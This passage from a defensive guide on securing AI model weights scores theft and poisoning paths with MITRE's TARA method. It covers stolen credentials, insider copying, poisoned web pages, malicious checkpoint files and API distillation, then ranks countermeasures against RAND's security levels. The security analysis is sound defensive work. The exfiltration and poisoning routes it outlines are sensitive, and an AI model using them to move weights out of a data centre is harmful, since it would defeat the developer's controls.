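The engineers choose three criteria: impact (weight 3), difficulty of detection (weight 1) and required sophistication (weight 2, lowering). All the weights and ratings are illustrative. They rate C1, the stolen researcher credential, 5 for impact because the thief gets a complete copy of the weights, 3 for difficulty of detection, and 2 for sophistication because stealing a login takes little skill:

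score of C1 = (3 × 5 + 1 × 3 + 2 × (6 − 2)) / 6 = 26/6 ≈ 4.3

S2, distillation through the API, gets 3 for impact because the copy is imperfect, 3 for detection, and 1 for sophistication because anyone can send questions. It scores 22/6, or 3.7. Training the copy takes a lot of money and computing power, but none of the three criteria covers that. S3, physical access at the partner cloud, gets 5 for impact, 3 for detection and 5 for sophistication, and scores 20/6, or 3.3.

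| Path | Impact | Difficulty of detection | Sophistication | Score | Score with sophistication at weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2: insider copies the weights | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| C1: stolen researcher credential | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| D1: poisoned web pages | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| C3: malicious code in a checkpoint file | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| S1: flaw in the inference server | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
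| S2: distillation through the API | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| D2: contractor alters fine-tuning data | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| S3: physical access at the partner cloud | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3.3 | 4.5 |

C2 ranks first because an insider needs only the skills of their own job and knows which transfers attract attention. D1 is the hardest to detect because the few hundred poisoned documents are mixed in with billions of others. D2 is easier to catch because reviewers read at least some of the contractors' answers.

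D1 ranks third although nobody knows whether it would work on a model with one trillion weights. The three criteria don't cover the strength of the evidence. One of MITRE's 2020 scoring sheets covers it with a criterion called "prior use", which counts for more than any other on the sheet. The engineers decide against adding this criterion because so few thefts of weights are known that nearly every theft path would get the lowest rating, which would make the developer's most valuable asset look safe. Instead, they write the kind of evidence beside each score.

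### The threat matrix

TARA copies each score into the threat matrix, in the column of every type of attacker who could carry out the attack.

| Path | Asset | Outsider | Insider | Supplier | Customer | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | Stored weights | | 4.8 | | | |
| C1 | Stored weights | 4.3 | | | | |
| D1 | Training data | 4.2 | | | | |
| C3 | Stored weights | 4.0 | 4.0 | | | |
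| S1 | Weights on running servers | 3.8 | | | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| S2 | The model's abilities | | | | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| D2 | Training data | | | 3.5 | | |
| S3 | Weights at the partner cloud | | | 3.3 | | |

The same attack can score differently in different places. The engineers rate S1's difficulty of detection 4 at the partner cloud, where they can't inspect the administration tools, and 3 in their own data centre, which gives S1 scores of 3.8 and 3.7 respectively. MITRE's 2020 rule is to rank such an attack by its higher score and note the lower one beside it.

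Wynn and colleagues also add up the columns, but the totals depend on how finely the catalogue divides attacks. In their example, a network switch totals 105 and a voice gateway 94, which should mean that the switch is more open to attack. Two of the entries are variants of the buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends more data than a program has reserved space for. Each scores 3.6 and appears in all three attacker columns, so together they add 21.6 points to the switch's total. Merging them into one entry would lower that total by 10.8 without any change to the switch.

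The example developer's outsider column adds up to 16.3 and its insider column to 8.8. The outsider total is higher because that column has four entries and the insider column has two, so the difference is a poor reason to spend twice as much on defending against outsiders. The engineers therefore leave the totals out.

They also restrict who can read the matrix, because a thief could use it to see which attacks the company takes least seriously. According to Wynn and colleagues, the US defence department typically treats a table that links attacks to a deployed system as classified.

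### Why the default misleads about states

TARA's default model assumes that an attack is less likely if it requires great sophistication. Wynn and colleagues state this assumption and say that an organisation may have to adapt the model to the attacker it has in mind.

The assumption is reasonable for opportunistic attackers. There are many of them, few have rare skills, and those who do can usually find an easier victim. If a thousand criminals want the developer's weights and only one can forge an attestation, S3 is less likely than a stolen login.

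An intelligence agency that wants a particular AI model won't switch to an easier target. It already employs specialists, so before the operation begins it has mostly overcome the difficulty that a high sophistication rating describes. It may even prefer a demanding attack if that attack is less likely to be noticed. The default scoring model nevertheless gives S3 the lowest score of the eight.

If the engineers give sophistication zero weight, C1 scores 4.5, S2 scores 3.0 and S3 scores 4.5. S3 rises from last place to tie with C1 and C3 for third, and S2 drops to last. Wynn and colleagues similarly gave zero weight to the attacker's skills and resources, to detection and to attribution in their worked example.

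The engineers can also calculate where S2 and S3 change places. With a weight of w on sophistication, the two scores are:

- S2 = (12 + 5w) / (4 + w)
- S3 = (18 + w) / (4 + w)

The scores for S2 and S3 are equal when 12 + 5w = 18 + w, which gives w = 1.5. So S3 ranks above S2 only for someone who thinks sophistication matters less than half as much as impact. The engineers have no measurement that could settle how much weight sophistication should get.

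Setting the sophistication weight to zero also has a drawback, because forging an attestation and guessing a password then count as equally easy. Difficulty matters even to an OC4 operation, which has only about 100 people and a year. The engineers therefore keep two matrices, one for OC1 to OC3 with a sophistication weight of 2 and one for OC4 with a weight of zero. They don't compare scores across the matrices, such as S3's 4.5 in one and C1's 4.3 in the other, because the scores come from different models. They then choose countermeasures for the attacks near the top of either matrix.

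### Probabilities along one path

To judge how likely an attack is to succeed, the engineers have to estimate a probability for each step. They condense C1 into three steps and assume that someone attempts it:

1. The attacker takes over a researcher's session: 0.5.
2. They obtain a complete copy of the weights: 0.4.
3. They send the copy out unnoticed: 0.3.

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06

The multiplication is correct only if each figure is the chance of success for an attacker who has already completed the earlier steps. The engineers got the 0.3 from the network team, who were thinking of an intruder with no special permissions. Someone who has completed step two controls a research job, and suppose research jobs may send results to outside partners. The chance at step three is then 0.9:

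0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18

The true risk is three times the first estimate. It is easy to underestimate the risk this way when one team knows the storage and another knows the network, since each can give a sensible estimate without considering what the attacker has already achieved.

If each attempt has a 0.06 probability of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46%. If the probability is 0.18, the chance is 86%.

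Whether the attempts are independent depends on what the engineers were unsure about. Suppose they chose 0.3 for the third step because they don't know whether the data centre has an unmonitored exit. If there is one, all ten attackers can use it, and if there isn't, all ten fail. Each attacker gets through the first two steps with a chance of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the total is:

0.3 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.27

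A single attempt still has a 6% chance of succeeding, but ten attempts now have only a 27% chance, and the total can't exceed 30% however many times the attacker tries. If the engineers wrote down "0.3" without the reason, no one reading it later could tell which calculation applies. They could also resolve their uncertainty about an exit by looking for one, which they couldn't do with uncertainty about an attacker's luck.

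An attack tree extends the calculation to several paths. Probabilities multiply at an AND node, each conditional on the steps before it, while at an OR node the chances of failure multiply:

- AND: p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ
- OR, for independent branches: p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With the original figure of 0.3 for the exit, a small tree looks like this:

- Goal: an outsider obtains a copy of the stored weights (OR): 0.088
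  - C1, stolen credential (AND): 0.06
    - Take over a session: 0.5
    - Obtain a complete copy: 0.4
    - Send it out: 0.3
  - C3, malicious checkpoint file (AND): 0.03
    - A researcher loads the file: 0.2
    - The job can read a complete copy: 0.5
    - The code sends it out: 0.3

The 0.088 is 1 − 0.94 × 0.97, which assumes that outsiders try both paths. An attacker who can make only one attempt would choose C1, with a 0.06 chance of success. The two branches share the exit, so they aren't fully independent. If the 0.3 again represents doubt about whether an exit exists, the result is 0.3 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), or 0.084. The difference is small here, but it would grow with each additional path that used the same exit.

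### Attackers who know more than the analyst

The tree leaves out the probability that anyone attempts an attack. Some methods include it, most simply by multiplying threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that the attack works) and consequence. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, reject this formula for deliberate attacks, mainly because attackers often know things the analyst doesn't and use that knowledge to decide when and where to strike. The formula's terms are then correlated, and ignoring the correlation can reverse a ranking.

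For example, suppose two attacks would have the same consequence, so only their likelihood affects the ranking. In the first, the inference software has an exploitable flaw half the time, and a patient attacker tests each new version and attacks only when the flaw is present. The chance of an attack and the chance that the server is vulnerable both average 0.5, so the formula gives 0.25. But the attacker succeeds whenever the flaw exists, so the true figure is 0.5. In the second, there is a 0.6 chance that other attackers try stolen logins, and their chance of success is 0.6 whatever state the system is in, so the formula correctly gives 0.36. It therefore ranks the stolen login above the software flaw, although the flaw is the greater danger.

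Brown and Cox add that if attackers learn which target the analyst thinks unlikely, they can choose that one, making the estimate less accurate than a random guess. They also cite research that found experts' forecasts of what nations and political leaders would do to be slightly less useful than random guesses.

Brown and Cox were replying to a letter by Barry Ezell, who had defended such estimates. By their account, he argued that intelligence analysts do take terrorists' knowledge into account, and that toy examples don't show whether the methods Brown and Cox prefer would work on a real terrorism problem. They answer that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula gets a ranking wrong in practice.

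The dispute gives the example developer a reason to estimate the technical steps of an attack but not the attacker's intentions. The engineers can test whether a stolen session gives access to a checkpoint. They have no comparable way to find out whether a foreign agency will try to steal a checkpoint this year, so they record that as an assumption in the threat model.

### Other scoring systems

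Wynn and colleagues found no generally accepted way to rank attacks. The available systems measure different things, so a 4 in one can't be converted into a score in another.

| System | What it rates | What goes into the rating |
|---|---|---|
| TARA's default | An attack on a given system | Impact, recovery, sophistication, attribution and others, with adjustable weights |
| DREAD | A threat to a piece of software | Damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users, discoverability |
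| CVSS | A flaw in software | Impact and ease of exploitation; whether attackers use the flaw and a fix exists; the possible loss to one organisation |
| DACCA | An attack by a capable adversary | Attractiveness to the attacker, chance of success, impact |
| ISO/SAE 21434's attack potential | How feasible an attack on a vehicle is | Time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity, equipment |

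**DREAD** belongs to a threat modelling method that Microsoft developed in 2003. The analyst rates each of five factors low, medium or high, converts the ratings to numbers, calculates a score and converts it back to a word. Two of the factors suit weight theft badly. Reproducibility hardly matters, because a thief has to succeed only once and nobody can undo the leak. A low discoverability rating is little reassurance when the attacker is a state that can search for years.

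**CVSS**, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, uses fixed equations, so two companies can compare their scores for the same flaw. Its details have changed since Wynn and colleagues described them in 2011. The example developer can use CVSS to decide which flaw in its inference software to fix first. It can't use CVSS to rank its eight paths, because a researcher who copies a checkpoint with valid permission (C2) doesn't exploit a software flaw.

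**DACCA**, an earlier MITRE project, uses the adversary's aims, resources and fear of getting caught to estimate how attractive an attack is. One table combines attractiveness and chance of success into a threat level, and a second combines threat level and impact into a risk level. Estimating attractiveness would help with S3, which a criminal would find unattractive but a state might not. But the tables fix the criteria, so the developer couldn't add one or change how much each counts.

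The vehicle standard ISO/SAE 21434 rates feasibility separately from impact. TARA combines them into a single number, so S3's severe impact and great difficulty offset each other and give a moderate 3.3. Separate ratings would be better because they would show managers that S3 is catastrophic but that few people can carry it out.

### Objections to the arithmetic

The ratings from 1 to 5 are ranks. An impact of 5 is worse than an impact of 4, but the scale doesn't define how much worse, so the average of several ratings has no clear meaning, and the order of two attacks can depend on how the engineers number the levels. Suppose they had numbered the five impact levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The top level would describe the same losses, but S3 would score 23/6, or 3.8, and overtake S2.

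Adding also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. An attack that does no real harm (impact 1) but is very easy and nearly impossible to detect scores (3 + 5 + 10)/6 = 3.0. That would count as a moderate risk in TARA, only 0.3 points below the theft of the weights from the partner cloud. One of MITRE's 2020 calculators avoids this by multiplying likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5, so a harmless attack gets at most 5 points out of 25.

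The engineers could give the numbers a meaning by defining each level. If each step up in impact meant ten times the loss, and each step up in likelihood meant ten times the probability, the levels would be logarithms, and adding them with equal weights would rank attacks by expected loss (probability times loss). This requires estimates of loss and probability that are accurate to within about a factor of ten. The engineers may have such estimates for a stolen laptop, but they don't have them for a stolen model.

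*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) is the best-known critique of multiplying ranks. Cox's risk matrix is a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a priority such as low, medium or high. It differs from TARA's threat matrix, which lists attacks by score. Cox found that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two.

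The grid performs worst when severe events are rare and frequent ones mild. Take a grid with two levels on each side, divided at 0.5, where loss runs from 0 to 1:

| Event | Probability | Loss | Cell | Priority | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 | 0.375 | Low, low | Low | 0.14 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.65 | Low, high | Medium | 0.065 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.1 | High, low | Medium | 0.065 |

The grid places B and C above A, although A has more than twice the expected loss. When two events each have a probability and loss that add up to 0.75, the grid either gives them the same priority or puts the smaller risk first. Cox calls the grid "worse than useless" in such cases, because a coin toss would do better whenever the priorities differ.

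Cox's criticism applies under particular conditions. According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), part of his argument about ranking errors assumes that probability and impact are independent and that all their values are equally common. In a passage from his paper quoted by the software company Wolters Kluwer, Cox concedes that matrices can be very useful when probability and impact rise together, but he suspects that it may be common for one to fall as the other rises. This is probably the case for an AI developer, which can expect clumsy attempts on its accounts every day and a well-planned theft of its weights perhaps once in many years.

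TARA uses a weighted average instead of a grid, but its three bands lose detail in the same way. C2 (4.8) and C3 (4.0) both count as serious and S1 (3.8) counts as moderate, although C3's score is much closer to S1's than to C2's. The engineers therefore give managers the scores and treat the bands as rough labels.

Scoring also has defenders. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu examined Cox's concern using a case of contaminated blood, and accept that a risk matrix can help people discuss which risks are high or low. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) points out that even simple scoring models can beat intuition, provided someone checks their predictions against actual outcomes.

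That condition is hard to meet in weight security. A bank can compare its scores with thousands of frauds, but an AI developer has only one or two known leaks of a leading model to compare with. Until there is more evidence, nobody can say whether the ranking in the threat matrix is better than an experienced engineer's guess. Unlike a guess, though, it shows the ratings behind it, so a colleague can dispute them one at a time.

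Eight to Late also recommends multi-attribute utility theory, a set of methods that derive scores from consistent choices between outcomes. MITRE lists the theory among the ways to assess risk in TARA. The developer can apply its central idea by asking managers whether they accept the trade-offs that the weights imply. The weights of 3 for impact and 1 for difficulty of detection imply that one extra point of impact is as bad as three extra points of difficulty of detection. If the managers disagree, the weights are wrong.

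### Disagreement and rare catastrophes

Wynn and colleagues expect assessors to disagree whichever model they use, because people rate attacks according to their own background and experience. They recommend using several assessors to even out individual biases. This works when the assessors err in different directions. If they all trust the company's researchers, they will all underrate C2, and adding more assessors won't correct the score.

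An average can also hide a disagreement that the managers should hear about. The engineers ask three colleagues to rate separately, before any discussion, the sophistication that S3 requires. Their ratings of 3, 4 and 5 produce scores of 4.0, 3.7 and 3.3. The average of 3.7 would put S3 level with S2, but the scores range from the bottom of the table to fourth place. The colleagues who gave 3 and 5 had rated different parts of the attack. The first had read how researchers built a recording device for under $1,000, and the second was thinking of later steps, such as reaching the partner's encrypted copy. The engineers decide to rate the whole path, so they keep the 5 and record the range.

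A scale that stops at 5 also can't distinguish a very bad loss from a far worse one. Suppose a nuisance attack has a 90% chance of causing $1 million of damage in a year, and a theft of the weights has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion, including harm to people outside the company. Their expected losses are $900,000 and $100 million. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives the nuisance attack 10 points (5 × 2) and the theft 5 points (1 × 5). The nuisance attack therefore ranks higher, although its expected loss is more than 100 times smaller.

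More impact levels would help only if the assessors could estimate such losses, and an estimated 1% chance could as easily be 0.1% or 5%. The engineers therefore add a rule that any path with an impact of 5 goes to the managers whatever its score, and that a low score alone is never enough reason to accept it. Under this rule, S3 goes to the managers even in the matrix where it comes last.

The engineers then run a sensitivity test by changing the inputs to see which conclusions still hold. MITRE's training questions cover whether the ranking surprises the assessors and whether different weights would improve the scores. Those are good questions, but a team that keeps adjusting the weights until the ranking no longer surprises it will only reproduce its original opinion, so the engineers write down the weights and ratings before starting the test.

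The engineers change one rating at a time by one point in the matrix for OC1 to OC3. C2 always stays first, though it ties with C1 if its impact falls to 4. C2 also ties for first with S1 in the matrix for states. The order lower down is much less stable. C3, S1, S2, D2 and S3 all score between 3.3 and 4.0, and one point of impact moves a score by 0.5, so a single changed opinion can reorder them. The engineers tell the managers that C2 is the clear first priority, that C1 is close behind, and that S1 and S3 are much more serious if the attacker is a state. They give the rest no firm order.

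## Choosing countermeasures from the ranking

The managers know that C2 (a researcher copies the weights) is their first priority and that C1 (a stolen researcher credential) is close behind, but they still have to decide which defences to buy. One defence may help against several attacks, and the best defence against C2 may cost more than blocking two lower-ranked attacks.

The second half of TARA deals with this choice, which Wynn and colleagues make separately for each asset because different assets face different attacks. The example developer's engineers begin with the weights in their own data centre. The four ways to steal them are C1, C2, C3 (malicious code in a checkpoint file) and S1 (a flaw in the inference server).

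### Rating a countermeasure

The assessor takes each pair of a countermeasure and an attack, and records what the countermeasure would do:

- **neutralise:** stop the attack
- **limit:** make it less likely or less harmful
- **detect:** reveal it
- **recover:** help to repair the damage

Each effect gets a grade of low, medium, high or very high. The grades matter because a list that only pairs countermeasures with threats can mislead. For example, a RAND table lists encrypting the weights and restricting access to them as mitigations for several threats, including model extraction. Encryption protects a stored file, but an attacker can calculate part of the model from the API's answers without accessing that file.

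The assessor then turns the grades into points and adds them up to get the countermeasure's utility. In MITRE's example, a countermeasure neutralises two attacks with high effectiveness, for 9 points each, and limits a third with medium effectiveness, for 5 points:

2 × 9 + 5 = 23

MITRE gives more points to countermeasures that neutralise or limit an attack than to those that detect it or help with recovery, though assessors may change the points. This weighting suits theft, since nobody can take back a leaked file, but it is less suitable for the destruction of checkpoints, where a good backup may be the best defence.

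Cost, also rated from 1 to 5, covers developing, integrating and maintaining the countermeasure. Dividing utility by cost gives a ratio for ranking countermeasures.

The engineers compare two measures. One is a hardware limit on all data leaving the data centre. The developer now has only a software limit. The other is a restricted research interface, which runs researchers' jobs without letting them read the weights. All the ratings are illustrative.

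| | Restricted interface | Outbound rate limit |
|---|---|---|
| C1: stolen credential | Neutralise, high: 9 | Limit, medium: 5 |
| C2: insider | Neutralise, high: 9 | Limit, low: 3 |
| C3: checkpoint file | Limit, medium: 5 | Limit, medium: 5 |
| S1: inference server | No effect | Limit, medium: 5 |
| Utility | 23 | 18 |
| Cost | 4 | 3 |
| Utility / cost | 5.8 | 6.0 |

The rate limit gets only 3 points against C2 because an insider can carry a drive out of the building. It still comes out slightly ahead because it is cheaper and also helps against S1.

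### Bringing the risk scores back in

The engineers spent a week scoring the attacks, but the ratio doesn't include those scores. The scores help decide which attacks reach this step. After that, every attack counts equally, so nine points against the most serious attack on the list count as much as nine points against the least serious.

A simple correction is to multiply the points for each attack by its risk score. If e is the number of points against an attack, r the attack's risk score and c the cost:

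- MITRE's ratio = (e₁ + … + eₙ) / c
- corrected ratio = (r₁e₁ + … + rₙeₙ) / c

The scores for OC1 to OC3 are 4.3 for C1, 4.8 for C2, 4.0 for C3 and 3.7 for S1 in the company's own data centre:

- interface: (4.3 × 9 + 4.8 × 9 + 4.0 × 5) / 4 = 25.5
- rate limit: (4.3 × 5 + 4.8 × 3 + 4.0 × 5 + 3.7 × 5) / 3 = 24.8

The interface now comes first, because it works best against the two highest-ranked attacks. With the scores for OC4, the rate limit comes first again, with 27.3 to the interface's 26.6. A state is much more likely than a criminal to find a flaw in the inference server, and the interface doesn't reduce that risk.

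None of these gaps is large enough to settle the choice. The risk scores are built from ranks and lie close together, with the highest of the eight paths scoring only about one and a half times as much as the lowest. The engineers therefore use the corrected ratio only to see which attacks a measure leaves open.

The cost rating also leaves out the work that researchers lose to a countermeasure. Wynn and colleagues describe another method, MORDA, developed for the US National Security Agency, which compares a countermeasure's benefits with the hindrance to users. It needs so many specialists that its use is limited to critical systems. Before giving the interface a 4 for cost, the example developer could at least ask its researchers to estimate how much it would delay their work.

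### From single measures to a set

The developer can buy more than one measure, so it needs the cheapest set that gives enough protection. Somebody must first define how much protection is enough. One of MITRE's sample rules requires at least one highly effective countermeasure for every attack, though assessors can combine weaker ones to meet that standard. Where no countermeasure neutralises the attack, the rule also requires one that detects it.

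The engineers choose a similar rule. Every path needs a highly effective measure that neutralises it or, if none exists, one measure that limits it and another that detects it. They add three more candidates to their list.

| Measure | Effect | Utility | Cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login sessions that work on one device only | Neutralises C1, medium (7) | 7 | 1 | 7.0 |
| Outbound rate limit | As above | 18 | 3 | 6.0 |
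| Restricted interface | As above | 23 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Checkpoint format that can't run code | Neutralises C3, high (9) | 9 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Alarm for unusual memory reads on inference servers | Detects S1, medium (3) | 3 | 1 | 3.0 |

If the engineers buy from the top of the table until they meet the rule, they buy all five measures, at a total cost of 11. But they could leave out the first measure, even though it has the best ratio, because the interface already neutralises C1 with high effectiveness. The other four meet the rule at a cost of 10, and no cheaper set does. The ranking doesn't reflect this because each ratio is calculated for one measure on its own, and the value of adding a measure depends on what the others already cover.

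The result also depends on the selection rule. In their worked example, Wynn and colleagues assumed that no countermeasure is completely effective and required at least two for each attack. The example developer could meet that rule with the rate limit, the interface and the alarm, at a cost of 8. This selection would leave out the safe file format, the only measure that prevents C3. A rule can also be too strict. In another of MITRE's examples, two attacks had no acceptable solution.

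Five measures can form only 31 sets, so the engineers can check them all by hand. Each additional measure roughly doubles the number of sets. Wynn and colleagues looked at five sets in their example and chose the cheapest, which they call optimal only among those they tried. They suggest starting the search with the measures that have the best ratios, to find a good set early.

Adding up points also assumes the measures work independently. A rate limit, for example, does little if nobody watches the traffic. Two measures may also fail together. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices on each link between sites and want them from different suppliers, so that one supplier's mistake can't defeat both. TARA would give two identical devices the same points as two different ones. MITRE has a separate tool, PALMA, that can represent such dependencies. Wynn and colleagues tried it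 with TARA's data and got a range of solutions, but thought the data and the tool needed better calibration.

Each recommendation to the managers should state the measure, the attacks it addresses and what could happen without it. For example, the engineers write that the interface addresses C1 and C2 and partly addresses C3, and that without it, someone could copy the complete weights using any one of 40 researchers' accounts.

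### Five ready-made levels

A developer can also skip most of this work and adopt somebody else's list of countermeasures. In 2024, RAND defined five security levels, each for the attacker class with the same number.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Agreement among RAND's experts about the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Broad |
| SL2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically | Broad |
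| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Differences over details |
| SL4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Deep differences |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Deep differences |

Each level has a definition that states the aim and a benchmark that lists measures RAND expects to achieve it. The SL4 benchmark includes four independent layers of security, regular attempts by the developer's own testers to get the weights out, and confidential computing. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points of the system.

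SL5 adds eight independent security layers, supervision of everyone who enters, routine inspection of devices, and strict limits on who may supply hardware and software. Weights not in production use stay on a network with no outside connection.

RAND's detailed report on SL3, from August 2026, contains 262 controls aimed at 31 attack vectors. RAND designed them so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months, but that timescale is a design aim and isn't based on companies that have finished the work. A company starting from nothing would have to introduce about five controls a week to finish in a year, or ten a week to finish in six months, though most developers will already have some of them.

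Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 Standard has only 43 controls, in ten groups. The task force chose controls that take years to prepare, such as special buildings, new chip features and trained staff, because a company can't add them quickly once it needs them. SL5 also requires other controls. Most of these will come from existing government standards, and later versions of the draft should list them.

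### How an overlay works

Both control sets build on NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls. Many of its entries have blanks that an organisation fills in, such as how often to run a test or which actions need two people's approval. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular use by selecting controls, filling in some of the blanks and adding guidance, but it leaves the original requirements in force.

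The US government already works this way. *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019), published by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, links the government's insider-threat rules to controls in the catalogue. Thiergart and colleagues chose the format because high-security organisations already use the catalogue and the format lets them see exactly what SL5 would add.

One control in the SL5 Standard, SC-7(10), shows how an attack becomes a requirement:

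1. **Attack.** Someone inside the data centre sends the weights out over the network, as in C1 and C2.
2. **NIST's control.** The organisation must prevent information from leaving without permission and must test this at intervals it chooses.
3. **SL5 guidance.** Hardware must cap the data leaving a weight enclave, an isolated network for the machines that read the weights directly. The cap should hold even if nobody notices the theft.
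4. **Local value.** The company sets the cap according to the size of its model and the time it wants to gain. It also fills in the interval between tests, which the SL5 guidance leaves open.

At the example developer's present limit of 50 GB of outgoing data a day, a thief could steal the smallest useful copy of the weights, half a terabyte at 4 bits per weight, in ten days. To make the theft take two years, the developer would have to cap outgoing data at about 685 MB a day, or 63 kilobits per second, roughly the speed of a dial-up modem.

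Such a low cap would shut out most customers. Ten million answers a day of about 4 kilobytes each add up to 40 GB, and the cap would let through less than 2% of that. Thiergart and colleagues state that their control assumes a model much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave, and that other controls are necessary when it isn't. They suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or sending out only summaries. The protected network in their design has no public services.

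### Ranking locally or adopting a level

The local ranking fits the example developer better because it covers the partner cloud's administration tools and leaves out backup tapes. RAND calls its benchmarks a rough tool and accepts that the best arrangement for a given organisation may differ from them.

Because RAND's levels cover only theft, a developer could meet SL3 and still train on poisoned web pages (D1) or poisoned answers from a contractor (D2). The SL5 Standard requires companies to hold outside data in a separate area and screen it, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening won't stop a sophisticated attacker. Research ideas need another kind of protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five separate levels for them, built around compartmentalisation, where each employee learns only part of what the company knows.

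However, a ready-made level can reveal what a local analysis has missed. The engineers' five measures are all technical. None covers vetting the 40 researchers or helping an employee who is being blackmailed, although insiders top the ranking. Thiergart and colleagues devote a large part of their standard to personnel, with five tiers of vetting and monitoring. RAND warns that extra investment in one category, such as malicious code, doesn't make up for a gap in another, such as bribery. TARA's sums hide such gaps unless the selection rule requires every attack to be covered.

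Levels should also make companies easier to compare. An outsider can't compare the example developer's corrected ratio of 25.5 with another company's, because each company picks its own ratings, whereas "SL3" refers to a published list of measures. But companies can weaken the term. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a developer that promises security "generally aligned" with RAND's levels, by which it means their goals and principles, not the listed measures. The review calls the qualifier vague. Letting a company choose other measures is reasonable, but someone then has to check that they work as well as the listed ones, which makes the standard much less convenient.

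The hardest part to judge is how much a countermeasure will hinder research. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding inside a weight enclave and require all code to be tested and signed before it runs. A researcher who now tries an idea in ten minutes might have to wait for a review, although quicker experiments are allowed on the wider protected network, away from the most sensitive models. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought theft was unavoidable unless the number fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about rate limits, which some considered extremely useful and cheap, and others ineffective and very disruptive.

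A company that accepts these costs alone may fall behind its competitors. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, gives this in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* as one reason the market won't produce enough security. The other is that much of the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model would fall on people outside the company. Nevo wants the US government to help develop the tools now, so that companies can use them quickly if they have to. The framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends SL4 for models that reach a first threshold in automating AI research, but it also stresses that the whole field has to adopt it.

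The example developer can use both approaches. Its threat model includes OC4, so its target is SL4. RAND generally advises companies to complete one level before investing in the next, but to start early on measures that take a long time. The engineers therefore use the 262 SL3 controls as a checklist and their own ranking to decide the order. They add their own defences against poisoning and start on the hardware rate limit immediately.

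### Could SL5 hold off a state?

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of SL5 than the 2024 study, arguing that companies could build such facilities today with proven technology. The facilities would use strict partitions, devices that let data flow in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that key components behave correctly.

But these facilities would run only finished models, with limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that trains new models and changes its code every day couldn't work under those conditions. Nevo concludes that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a state's priority operations, and that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars.

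Some supporters expect more from SL5 than its definition promises. They take it to mean an 80% to 90% chance that one of a leading state's top cyber operations would fail to steal the weights over two years. Critics reply that nobody can protect a file in daily use against such an effort for that long. They argue that RAND's list leaves out standard espionage techniques, and that companies would never accept the isolation and supplier limits that SL5 requires. In their experience, organisations that ask for this much security usually settle for a weaker substitute and treat it as equivalent.

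Part of the disagreement is about the attacker. Supporters have in mind a state's most important cyber operation of the year, which is a smaller effort than the state would put into one of its most important goals overall. The critics consider two years unrealistic even if the attacker makes only that smaller effort.

The supporters' figure is demanding. If the risk is the same in each of the eight quarters, a 90% chance of lasting two years requires

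1 − 0.9^(1/8) ≈ 1.3%

as the highest acceptable chance of theft per quarter. For 80%, the limit is about 2.8%. Nobody has data that could confirm such a figure, and a few quiet years wouldn't prove it, because a successful state operation may stay secret. RAND's definition is more modest. It asks for a system that could "plausibly be claimed to thwart most" such operations, and sets neither a period nor a percentage.

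The critics' doubts about adoption are better supported than their prediction of failure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page about the group behind the SL5 Standard, concedes that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that companies will probably automate AI research before they reach it. The task force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

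The example developer's managers still exclude OC5, but they ask the architects of the next data centre to leave room for a weight enclave, because adding one to a finished building would be much harder.

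## Testing the analysis and redoing it

The example developer now has a ranking and a list of defences to buy, but TARA has no step that checks either of them. To answer Shostack's question "Did we do a good job?", the engineers write their own criteria:

- Every asset has a named owner who knows where it is and who can reach it.
- Every elimination has evidence that someone could check again today.
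- Assessors who work separately produce similar rankings.
- Authorised attackers who get in use routes that the threat model predicted.

The engineers can check owners and evidence by reading through their records. To compare rankings, they ask a second group to rate the eight remaining paths without seeing the original scores. Eight paths form 28 pairs. If the groups agree on the order of C pairs and disagree on D, a common measure of agreement is:

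τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

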